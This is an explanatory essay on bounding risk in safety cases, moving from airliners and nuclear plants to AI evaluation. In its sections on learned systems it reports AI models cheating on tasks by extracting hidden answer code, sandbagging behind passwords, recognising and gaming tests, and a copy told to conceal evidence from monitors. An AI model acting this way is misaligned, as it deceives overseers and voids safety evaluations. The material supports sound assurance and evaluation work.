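Long arguments offer more chances for error. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, one analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although any observers would necessarily find that their planet had survived. Their corrected estimate was below 10⁻¹² per year. The conclusion held despite the flaw in the argument, which is a reminder that H may be small.

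Doubts about separate assumptions can add up. If a bound rests on ten assumptions and the analyst is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10 per cent, which is the case if no two can be false together. The chance is about 9.6 per cent if the assumptions are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and only 1 per cent if they are all true or all false together. An analyst who does not know how they are related has to use 10 per cent, the same doubt as in the airliner example. To get the total below 9 × 10⁻⁵, the analyst would have to be more than 99.9991 per cent sure of each assumption.

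Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* for part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part is the claim that the developer would notice any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has seven components, including that monitoring detects every such attack within one day. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, an assessor has to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues consider that level of confidence extremely difficult to reach, and the complete safety case contains many more components.

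Bloomfield and Rushby proposed adding doubts as a general method, but no longer recommend it in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They object that it largely ignores how an argument works. Several claims may support the same conclusion in different ways, so one could be false without affecting the conclusion. This is a good objection where evidence overlaps, but a bounding argument needs all its premises, so the doubts about them do add together.

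Barrett and colleagues also notice that more thorough safety cases tend to get lower scores because they list more claims. But an assumption adds the same doubt whether or not anybody writes it down, so omitting it only makes the score misleading.

Some false assumptions do much more damage than others. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the doubts about each assumption, and H₁, H₂ and so on the risks if each is false, then the total risk is at most

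L + x₁H₁ + x₂H₂ + …,

provided the mistakes don't make each other worse. Suppose the analyst has 1 per cent doubt about each of ten assumptions. If one of them is false, the risk is 10⁻², but if any of the other nine is false, it is only 10⁻⁵. The one assumption then contributes 10⁻⁴ and the other nine together contribute 9 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or 9 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly all further work should go into that one assumption.

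This also explains why a 95 per cent upper bound from testing can be good enough, even though it seems to leave 5 per cent doubt. After n tests without a failure, the bound is 3/n. If the assessor started with a uniform prior and the true rate is above the bound, the rate averages only 4/n. This kind of parameter uncertainty therefore has a low H, whereas a wrong model of the cooling system raised the risk by a factor of 10,000.

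### Uncredited mitigations as a hidden margin

A developer might reply that the calculation gave no credit for the safeguards, so they provide a large margin if another assumption is wrong. This is true only if the safeguards still work when that assumption fails.

Let m be the chance that a mitigation fails when the argument is sound, and k the chance that it fails when the argument is not. If L and H are both calculated without credit, the real total is

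(1 − x)mL + xkH.

Suppose the airliner argument has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a mitigation is added that normally fails 1 time in 1,000. If the mitigation always fails when the argument is wrong, the total risk is still 10⁻³, because the mitigation has reduced only the part of the risk that was already negligible. If it works half the time in those cases, the total falls to 5 × 10⁻⁴. To get the total below 10⁻⁶, the mitigation has to fail no more than about 1 time in 1,000 in circumstances that the analyst did not foresee.

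The warehouse, whose fire records predated the battery-powered forklifts, shows how m and k can differ. The sprinkler might control 19 in 20 ordinary fires but do little against a burning battery. A fire door would probably be more useful, since it can slow many kinds of fire. Similarly, evaluators might fail to find the right way to prompt an AI model and conclude that it can't help with a certain attack. A user who later finds a better prompt may also get past a filter that the developer tested only with the earlier prompts.

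If a developer accepts doubt about the rest of the argument because uncredited mitigations are in place, it is therefore taking credit for those mitigations and needs evidence about k. Ordinary performance tests measure m, not k. Evaluators could learn about k by deliberately breaking an assumption, for example by testing the filter on dangerous answers written by a more capable model.

Such evidence is hardest to get for unknown dangers. In the cyber example, the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has invented. Barrett and colleagues point out that if there is any doubt about the monitoring, the developer then has to assess the risk, which is difficult for the same reason. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that people can withstand an attack they did not predict.

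### Remedies for model uncertainty

When experts can write down the competing models, an analyst can weight them. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describe how nuclear analysts use logic trees, in which each branch follows one set of defensible assumptions about a hazard such as flooding. The analysts weight each branch by its judged technical validity. If the engineers in the pump example gave the rival cooling model a weight of 1 per cent, the average risk would be

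0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ a year,

ten times the limit. Weighting is the decomposition again, with a separate x and H for each rival. It gives no weight to a model that nobody has thought of, unless the analyst adds a branch for "none of these" and finds some basis for its risk.

A sensitivity study requires less judgement, because the analyst does not have to estimate the probability of each rival model. If the result stays below the threshold under all of them, these probabilities do not matter. If the result exceeds the threshold under one rival, the analyst knows H for that rival but still needs x to calculate the total. Regulators often avoid this problem by accepting a consensus model, although wide acceptance does not reduce H if the model is wrong.

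Analysts who cannot justify exact values for x and H can use ranges, an approach known as imprecise probability. Suppose an assessor puts the doubt x between 1 and 10 per cent, and H between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². With L at 10⁻⁷, the total risk is between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. This exceeds a threshold of 10⁻⁶ whichever values are right, so there is no need to settle them. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, whether the risk is acceptable depends on the values, and a cautious regulator would use the top of the range.

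Conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from partial beliefs, works in a similar way and sometimes gives a confidence of zero. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because zero confidence means that the assessor's evidence has not ruled out an unfavourable claim.

Backup claims reduce H itself. Strigini notes that a safety analysis often contains material that would support a weaker claim if the main one failed, such as 10⁻⁴ if the 10⁻⁷ turned out to be wrong. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, yet regulators like to see it. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident in the backup claim even if the main claim is false. The airliner risk becomes

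0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

about a ninth of its previous value. The 90 per cent must apply when the main claim has already failed, so the backup should rest on different facts. Ord and colleagues describe a physics paper on the Large Hadron Collider that argued in this way. It gave reasons to expect any microscopic black holes to decay at once. If that was wrong, they should still be unable to lose their electric charge, and if that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

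Operation without accidents gradually reduces the remaining doubt. An accident rate of 10⁻² soon becomes implausible, because an airliner with that rate would probably have crashed. After n safe flights, the most worrying possibility is a rate of roughly 1/n, low enough for the airliner to have survived this long but still much higher than the claimed rate. The table applies this reasoning to Strigini's example. In the right-hand column, a backup claim of 10⁻⁴ is certain to hold if the main claim fails.

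| Flights without an accident | Upper bound on risk of next flight | Same, with backup claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 44,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The backup claim makes the early flights much safer to accept, but by 10,000 flights it no longer helps. Operating experience can also expose errors nobody thought to model, although passengers take the risk while it accumulates. If the airliner belongs to the bad 10 per cent, it will almost certainly crash before it completes 44,000 flights, so the chance of an accident in that time is about 10 per cent.

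This remedy therefore suits systems whose failures are tolerable, or which give warning through near misses that staff will notice, but not systems whose first failure could be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that flights are independent and that the design does not change. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to have enough evidence before they begin operational testing, because if that evidence is weak and test results may be correlated, a long run of successes can lower their confidence.

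### The objection that x and H are guesses

Nobody can measure x and H precisely, and putting guesses into a formula may make them look like knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the *Challenger* space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a related worry among practitioners, which it labels "confidence in confidence". An analyst who has assessed how far to trust an argument can still ask how far to trust that assessment.

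But an analyst who leaves x out has in effect set it to zero, since the total is then just L, and zero is also a guess, and a very optimistic one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to use rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Using words instead of numbers does not avoid the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

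Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. For the report that gave a probability of one in a billion, their revised estimate is one in a million. If there were a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value, that estimate would fall only to about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

An assessor can also choose one value and calculate what the other would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, instead of guessing both. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the feared accident would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, xH had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the doubt x was only 1 in 10,000, H had to be below 0.15 per cent. They said that nobody had given a substantive argument that H was below this level, but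 they did not claim that it was higher.

When an argument fails, the assessor falls back on what they believed before hearing it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has a lottery ticket. The assessor's model of the lottery may be wrong, perhaps because someone has rigged the lottery, but the assessor has no reason to think it was rigged in Bob's favour. So H should not automatically be 1. For a familiar kind of pump, an assessor can base H on how badly other pumps have performed when their safety claims proved wrong.

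Regulators may also say they have already allowed for doubt by setting strict thresholds and requiring several layers of protection. If so, adding xH and comparing the total with the same threshold could count the doubt twice. The comparison should instead use the risk society would actually tolerate. But a strict threshold is a poor allowance for doubt, because a company can meet it by lowering L, which barely changes the total in the airliner example. Layers of protection can reduce H if they still work when the main argument is wrong.

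Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. In aviation and nuclear power, decades of operating records could support such estimates. An assessor of a newly trained AI model has little comparable history and must start with the reasons the model might behave differently in use than in tests.

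## Where model uncertainty comes from in learned systems

Evaluators can test a learned system many times and still not know what the results mean. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out software tasks. METR uses the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

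GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
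| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The intervals show parameter uncertainty, and the differences between the rows show model uncertainty. Under the usual rule, the top of the interval is 3.5 times the estimate, but counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals without showing which rule is right. If a safety case required a horizon below 50 hours, the model would pass under the usual rule, even at the top of the interval, and fail under the other two.

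The right scoring rule depends on the harm being assessed. A forbidden shortcut is a failure if the worry is that a model could replace a team of researchers, but some of these shortcuts are examples of the feared ability if the worry is that it could break into computers. An analyst who can't decide between the rules would normally take the highest figure, "over 270 hours", but it is not an upper bound because METR does not consider its tasks reliable at such lengths. METR calls none of the three figures robust, and instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

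A bound on a learned system can also be wrong because failure rates differ between testing and use, evaluators missed some of the model's abilities, the model behaves differently when tested, copies of the model fail together, or later models improve faster than expected.

### Failure rates that depend on the situation

A bound from testing holds in use only if the tests have the same mix of easy and hard cases as use does, or a harder one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much a single failure rate can hide. They trained an object detector, a network that finds people and vehicles in images, on a public collection of driving scenes. They then counted how many people it missed in a separate set of 10,000 images. The upper bounds in the table follow from their counts if each person is an independent trial.

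| Conditions | People | Missed | Miss rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 24,650 | 8,549 | 35% | 35% |
| clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35% | 36% |
| rain, night | 375 | 157 | 42% | 46% |
| fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77% | 91% |

Suppose a delivery company uses this detector in a valley where 20 per cent of the people its vans meet are in fog at dawn or dusk. The miss rate would be about

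0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.43,

well above the 35 per cent bound for all conditions together. That bound is accurate for the original images, where fog at dawn or dusk accounts for fewer than 1 person in 1,000.

CUBICS counts successes and failures separately for each situation, then weights the results by how often each situation occurs. When the conditions are uncertain, it splits the observation between the possible situations, so a failure with an 80 per cent chance of having happened in rain counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. For the person detector, CUBICS gives the same average as pooling all the data, but about 21 times as much uncertainty on the method's own scale.

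These figures are estimates, not bounds. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS starts each situation with the equivalent of one success and one failure, so it estimates a one-in-three chance of detecting the next such truck. Until there are more data, an analyst who needs an upper bound on risk should assume that the detector never finds trucks in those conditions.

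To restore the bound, the company can calculate an upper bound for every situation and weight each by how often its vans meet that situation. It can also keep its vans off the road in situations with too little evidence. But ten conditions with two values each already make 1,024 situations, many of which will have few or no observations. The situations must also be labeled correctly, since Herd and colleagues found that counting clear-day results as fog made the detector look better in fog. They also acknowledge that failure rates can drift and that their method cannot account for situations nobody has listed. The second limit is serious for a general-purpose chatbot, because users keep finding new kinds of conversation.

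### Measured ability is a lower bound

In the earlier examples, q is the chance that the hypothetical AI model can help with an attempt at misuse. An upper bound on q has to cover the most that any user could get out of the model. Evaluators measure only what they got out of it themselves, which is a lower bound on its ability.

A model's measured performance can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it plan, use tools and correct its mistakes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on 139 questions that require such things as web browsing and reading files. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was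 6 points.

The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so Starace's result does not isolate the effect of a scaffold's structure. This hardly matters for a bound, because people who misuse a model can also choose its tools. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Developers therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve. The measured scores were probably too low, since all the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

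Computing budgets have a similar effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tests so that it can compare results over time. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in longer simulated attacks, and expects performance would still improve with more. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluators may allow fewer attempts than users will have. If a model solves a dangerous problem once in 100 tries on average, a user who makes 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

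Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven models that had learned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found a direction in each network's internal values that separated honest from sandbagged answers, and set the value along that direction to the level seen in honest answers. This recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the lost accuracy, about as much as retraining the model, and needed only two to five pairs of examples. Examples from school science were enough to bring out hidden hazardous knowledge, so evaluators might not need dangerous material to use the method.

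This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet justify an upper bound for other models. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the adjusted value came close to the honest one. Evaluators who make too small an adjustment would see no improvement and could conclude that the model isn't sandbagging. The direction also depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging. Evaluators of a new model may not know which of these to look for, or what its honest answers would look like.

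To set an upper bound on what a model can do, evaluators have to elicit its abilities at least as well as the most skilled user is likely to, with a margin for later tools. If users can retrain the model, evaluators have to retrain it too. They can check their methods by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model and asking a separate team to recover it. If the team fails, the result of the main evaluation is not an upper bound. Success gives better grounds for confidence, though an ability the model acquired in ordinary training may be harder to find than one the evaluators hid.

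### Models that recognise tests

Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, assume that it will act the same way when deployed. This assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. Apollo Research and OpenAI had described the training run in September 2025. On tests for misbehaviour, the share of answers whose written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during this stage. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero, although the model reasoned more about how graders might score its work.

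The effect on a bound depends on what fraction of the tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a fraction *a* and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at its real rate, *p*, in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*)*p*, so the evaluators have to divide it by 1 − *a* to get the real rate. If *a* is 0.206, the real rate is 1.26 times the measured one, which many bounds could allow for. If *a* is 0.8, it is five times the measured rate, and if *a* is 0.99, a hundred times. If the model might recognise every test, the results give no upper bound.

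The written reasoning gives only a minimum for *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal values of six openly available models. It scored above 0.7 for each model, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models directly whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. On the same scale, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, provided they answer honestly. But the scores also depend on elicitation, since a set of questions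 chosen for one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. However, OpenAI reports that o3's reasoning about being tested did affect how often the model misbehaved. A model might also behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. The test would then overstate the risk, and the bound would still hold.

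Safety training can improve a model's behaviour in tests without showing why it improved. In a test that put o3 under pressure to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples between the end of the earlier training stage and the model's release. Written reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell these explanations apart. In another test, where o3 found out that a high score would block its release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent over the same period. Deliberately low scores of this kind would also undermine a bound on the model's ability.

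One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real conversations and letting the new model write the last reply. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in such conversations, but the original model's style still affected whether other models judged the conversation to be a test.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal values can also suppress its internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used this method to make it act as it did with real users. Because they had trained in the difference, they could check the result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators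 this kind of access. Without that access, evaluators may have no way to estimate *a*, and the safest course is to give the model no credit for behaving well in tests.

### Copies that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities understates the risk if one cause can disable several protections, as with the warehouse's sprinkler and fire door. Copies of one trained model have the same weights, so they may all fail on the same input. Suppose a developer uses three copies to check each request, and each copy misses 1 dangerous request in 100. Multiplication gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. If the copies all miss the same requests, the joint rate is still 1 in 100.

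Using different models helps less than one might expect if they find the same cases difficult. Suppose two models each miss half of the dangerous requests in a difficult 1 per cent and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Each then misses about 0.6 per cent overall, and multiplying the averages gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the models fail independently within each group, the true joint rate is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025,

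about 70 times higher. In general, the joint rate exceeds the square of the average by the variance in difficulty between cases.

Li and colleagues' results show signs of such shared errors. Six models judged whether real conversations, some produced by each model, came from tests. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Those conversations had an average test score of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for a Gemini model's. Since all the conversations were real, a higher score means more mistakes, and judges from different companies made more mistakes on the same groups of conversations. This is a reason not to assume that models' errors are independent just because the models have different makers, though it does not show how often two safety filters would miss the same request.

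Copies can also influence each other. METR reports that in some of OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a developer uses one copy to monitor another, a message between them could defeat both protections.

Shared faults also change how large an accident can be. Suppose 1,000 clinics use copies of a model, and each copy gives dangerous advice on one day in 1,000. On average, one clinic a day has a problem, whether or not the failures are independent. But if the copies always fail together, all 1,000 clinics have a problem on the same day, about once every three years. The risk of a very large accident, such as one causing 1,000 or more deaths (a threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch), could therefore be acceptable if failures are independent but too high if they happen together.

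An analyst who does not know how the failures of two protections are related can still bound the chance that both fail, because it is never higher than the chance that the more reliable one fails. Using this bound means taking credit for only one protection. To claim more, the developer has to test the second protection on requests that have already got past the first. If it catches all of 300 such requests, and they are independent and representative, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate in those cases. The analyst can then multiply the first protection's failure rate by that bound.

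### Abilities that outrun the trend

A safety case sometimes has to cover a system that does not exist yet, such as the next version of a model or the same model with a year of better tools. An analyst may then extend the trend from past systems, but such a forecast can fail within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. In May, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

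A developer who used the November estimate to allow for a year of progress would have multiplied the current task length by 2.8 (2^(12/8)). The February estimate gives a factor of 5.9. AISI checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 over a year. That range covers only part of the parameter uncertainty and assumes that progress keeps to a single exponential curve, which AISI warns is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI's estimate from METR's software tasks was similar, at 4.2 months, but it came from fitting the same kind of curve to a similar selection of models, so the agreement is weak evidence that the curve will continue. METR's fallback judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol also rested partly on a long-term trend.

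Tests can become too easy. AISI's main set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. Such results give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Ability can also jump between versions of the same product. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An upper bound based on the earlier version would have been out of date.

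Developers can limit their reliance on forecasts by testing again before capabilities could exceed what the safety case allows. If the case holds for up to a fourfold increase in task length, it allows two doublings, which would take 16 months at the November rate, about 9 at the February rate, and 6 if the doubling time falls to 3 months. The developer should schedule the next test using the fastest defensible rate, and stop relying on the old bound once that date passes. A schedule does not protect against a sudden jump between versions, so each new version also needs its own tests before release, with tasks hard enough that the model fails some of them.

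### Narrow models that do not change

These difficulties are much smaller for some learned systems. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) separates the question of whether a system is safe in an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can fully specify, from the question of whether a trained model stays within certain limits for a given set of inputs. The second question is much easier to answer with a bound, especially if the developer stops changing the model and monitors its inputs.

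In an invented bottling plant, a model looks for cracks in images from a camera inside a closed, lit booth. It can only accept or reject a bottle. Four kinds of bottle and two lamp settings make eight situations. Engineers send 510 cracked bottles through the booth in each situation, about 4,100 in total, and the model catches them all. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 1 per cent in all eight situations at once. The bound for each situation is 5.1/n, where n is the number of cracked bottles tested in it, instead of the usual 3/n, because all eight bounds have to hold together. The overall miss rate is an average of the eight, so it is also at most 1 per cent, whatever the mix of bottles.

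A separate monitor checks brightness, focus and bottle shape, and sends anything outside the tested range to a person. Suppose at most 1 per cent of cracked bottles fall outside that range, and the monitor fails to flag at most 1 per cent of those. Even if the model misses all the cracked bottles that the monitor fails to flag, they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate.

The other problems also become measurable or disappear. Nobody can get more out of the model with a clever prompt, because it takes no prompt and has only two possible outputs. Engineers can mix test bottles with ordinary ones on the same conveyor, which leaves the model few cues for telling a test from normal operation. If the plant adds a second camera, they can run the same cracked bottles past both and count how many both miss. Since the model is frozen, they don't have to forecast its abilities.

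A simulation by Herd and colleagues supports the statistical part of this reasoning. They gave an imaginary detector a known failure rate in each of eight situations and ran it 5,000 times. The CUBICS estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for situations that rarely occurred. The simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions, including that the failure rate in each situation is fixed and that no situations fall outside the list. These assumptions are much closer to true in a closed booth than on a public road.

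The plant's bound also holds under more doubt. Suppose at most 1 bottle in 10,000 is cracked before inspection, and the plant accepts at most 1 cracked bottle in 100,000 leaving the factory. If the model misses cracks at the tested rate, at most about 1 bottle in a million leaves cracked. If the argument is wrong and the model misses every crack, up to 1 in 10,000 does. By the survival condition from the previous section, the bound therefore holds with a doubt of up to about 1 in 11.

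Some of that doubt remains, because the monitor checks only what the engineers thought to measure. A new glass supplier might deliver bottles whose cracks reflect light differently, while brightness, focus and shape all stay within range. Deliberately cracked test bottles may also differ from those that crack in production. Someone could also fool the model by altering an image too slightly for a brightness check to catch. The closed booth keeps out most people who might try this, but a similar model that accepts pictures from the public would lack that protection.

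Freezing a model is therefore not enough to support a bound. The driving detector also had one narrow job and did not change during testing, but there was almost no data for some of the conditions in its street scenes. A general-purpose language model may be frozen, but its users can type anything. Even at the bottling plant, the bound holds only until engineers retrain the model, and then they have to run another 4,100 cracked bottles through the booth.

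## Assuming that the AI component fails

Few AI components will work in a closed booth and face only a short list of situations, as the bottling model does. For the others, engineers can give the AI component no credit for reducing risk and rely on the conventional protections around it to keep the risk below the threshold. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reached this position in 2023 after working through two proposed uses of AI with nuclear companies and the Environment Agency. ONR's position is that where a failure could have significant consequences, users should set the AI component's probability of failure to 1 until someone finds a way to assess its uncertainty.

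The underlying reason, given by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), is that they know of no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a larger system. Engineers can still measure a narrow model's performance on a narrow task. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposed model for finding flaws in radiographs of welds, which must detect 90 per cent of unacceptable defects, with 95 per cent confidence. A test on 29 defective welds without a miss would be enough, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. But the result would hold only for radiographs like those in the test, and a nuclear protection system may be required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

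### From outputs to risk

The argument without credit has four steps:

1. List everything the component can do to the rest of the plant, including every signal it can send and every screen it can write on.
2. Assume that it does the worst of these things at the worst moment.
3. Work out how the plant would respond.
4. Add up the risk that the remaining protections leave, and compare it with the threshold.

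The outputs that engineers have to consider depend on how they connect the component, not on what they trained it to do. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, gives three ways to limit the outputs. The data format may allow only certain values, conventional software may cut off anything above a maximum, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far. If the component controls several settings, every combination has to be safe. Sequences of outputs also have to be safe. Adelard warns that learned components can be sensitive to noise and may oscillate when their input is almost constant, so engineers have to consider a valve that opens and closes every few seconds as well as one that stays shut.

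Without evidence that the AI component's failure is independent of other conditions, the analyst has to assume that it happens at the worst moment. For example, if a backup pump is under repair 1 per cent of the time, multiplying by 0.01 would treat the failure as independent of the repair. But the repair may itself produce sensor readings that the model never saw in training, and so cause the failure.

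### A monitor that only gives advice

A component can fail by doing nothing or by doing something wrong. Doing nothing only removes a protection. A wrong action can also create new demands on other protections or mislead the people who operate them.

The three regulators illustrate this with an AI system that decides which maintenance a turbine can do without. Its failure could affect safety more than it might appear to, because if the system cuts too much maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often. Those shutdowns may force the reactor to shut down too, which puts more demands on the reactor's safety systems.

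Suppose an AI monitor watches a water tank that cools radioactive material, and displays advice to the operators. The tank leaks at most once in 100 years. Operators who read the ordinary gauge miss at most 1 leak in 100. If they miss one, an automatic refill system fails at most 1 time in 1,000. The threshold is 10⁻⁶ accidents a year.

| What the monitor does | Leaks a year | Operators miss the leak | Refill fails | Accidents a year |
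|---|---|---|---|---|
| shows nothing | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| reports a normal level, and operators believe it | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| reports overfilling, and operators switch off the refill | 10⁻² | 1 | 1 | 10⁻² |

An analyst who considered only a silent monitor would accept it and miss the failure in the last row, where the monitor's advice defeats both protections even though the monitor controls nothing. An interlock that keeps the refill on whenever the water is low would bring the figure back to 10⁻⁵. A second refill system that fails at most 1 time in 20 when the first has failed would then reduce it to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold without any credit for the operators.

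Alternatively, the company could show that operators miss at most 1 leak in 20 even when the monitor reports a normal level. By the rule of three, this takes about 60 drills without a miss. The drills would have to resemble an ordinary night shift, since operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

Even the figure for a silent monitor may be too low, because the operators' miss rate of 1 in 100 dates from before the company installed the monitor. The three regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works, and so stop being an effective backup. Adelard adds that a monitor's performance can get worse while staff keep trusting it because of past experience. If operators get out of practice with the gauge and miss 1 leak in 10 when the monitor goes blank, the first row rises to 10⁻⁶. As with the human reviewer who relied on an automatic filter, the analyst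 needs the miss rate of operators who have worked with the monitor for years.

### A controller that can act

Now suppose that an AI controller adjusts a valve supplying cooling water. If the equipment overheats, a conventional trip shuts it down, and fails at most 1 time in 10,000. If the trip fails, a relief system fails at most 1 time in 1,000. The old controller caused overheating once in ten years, so the risk was

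0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ accidents a year.

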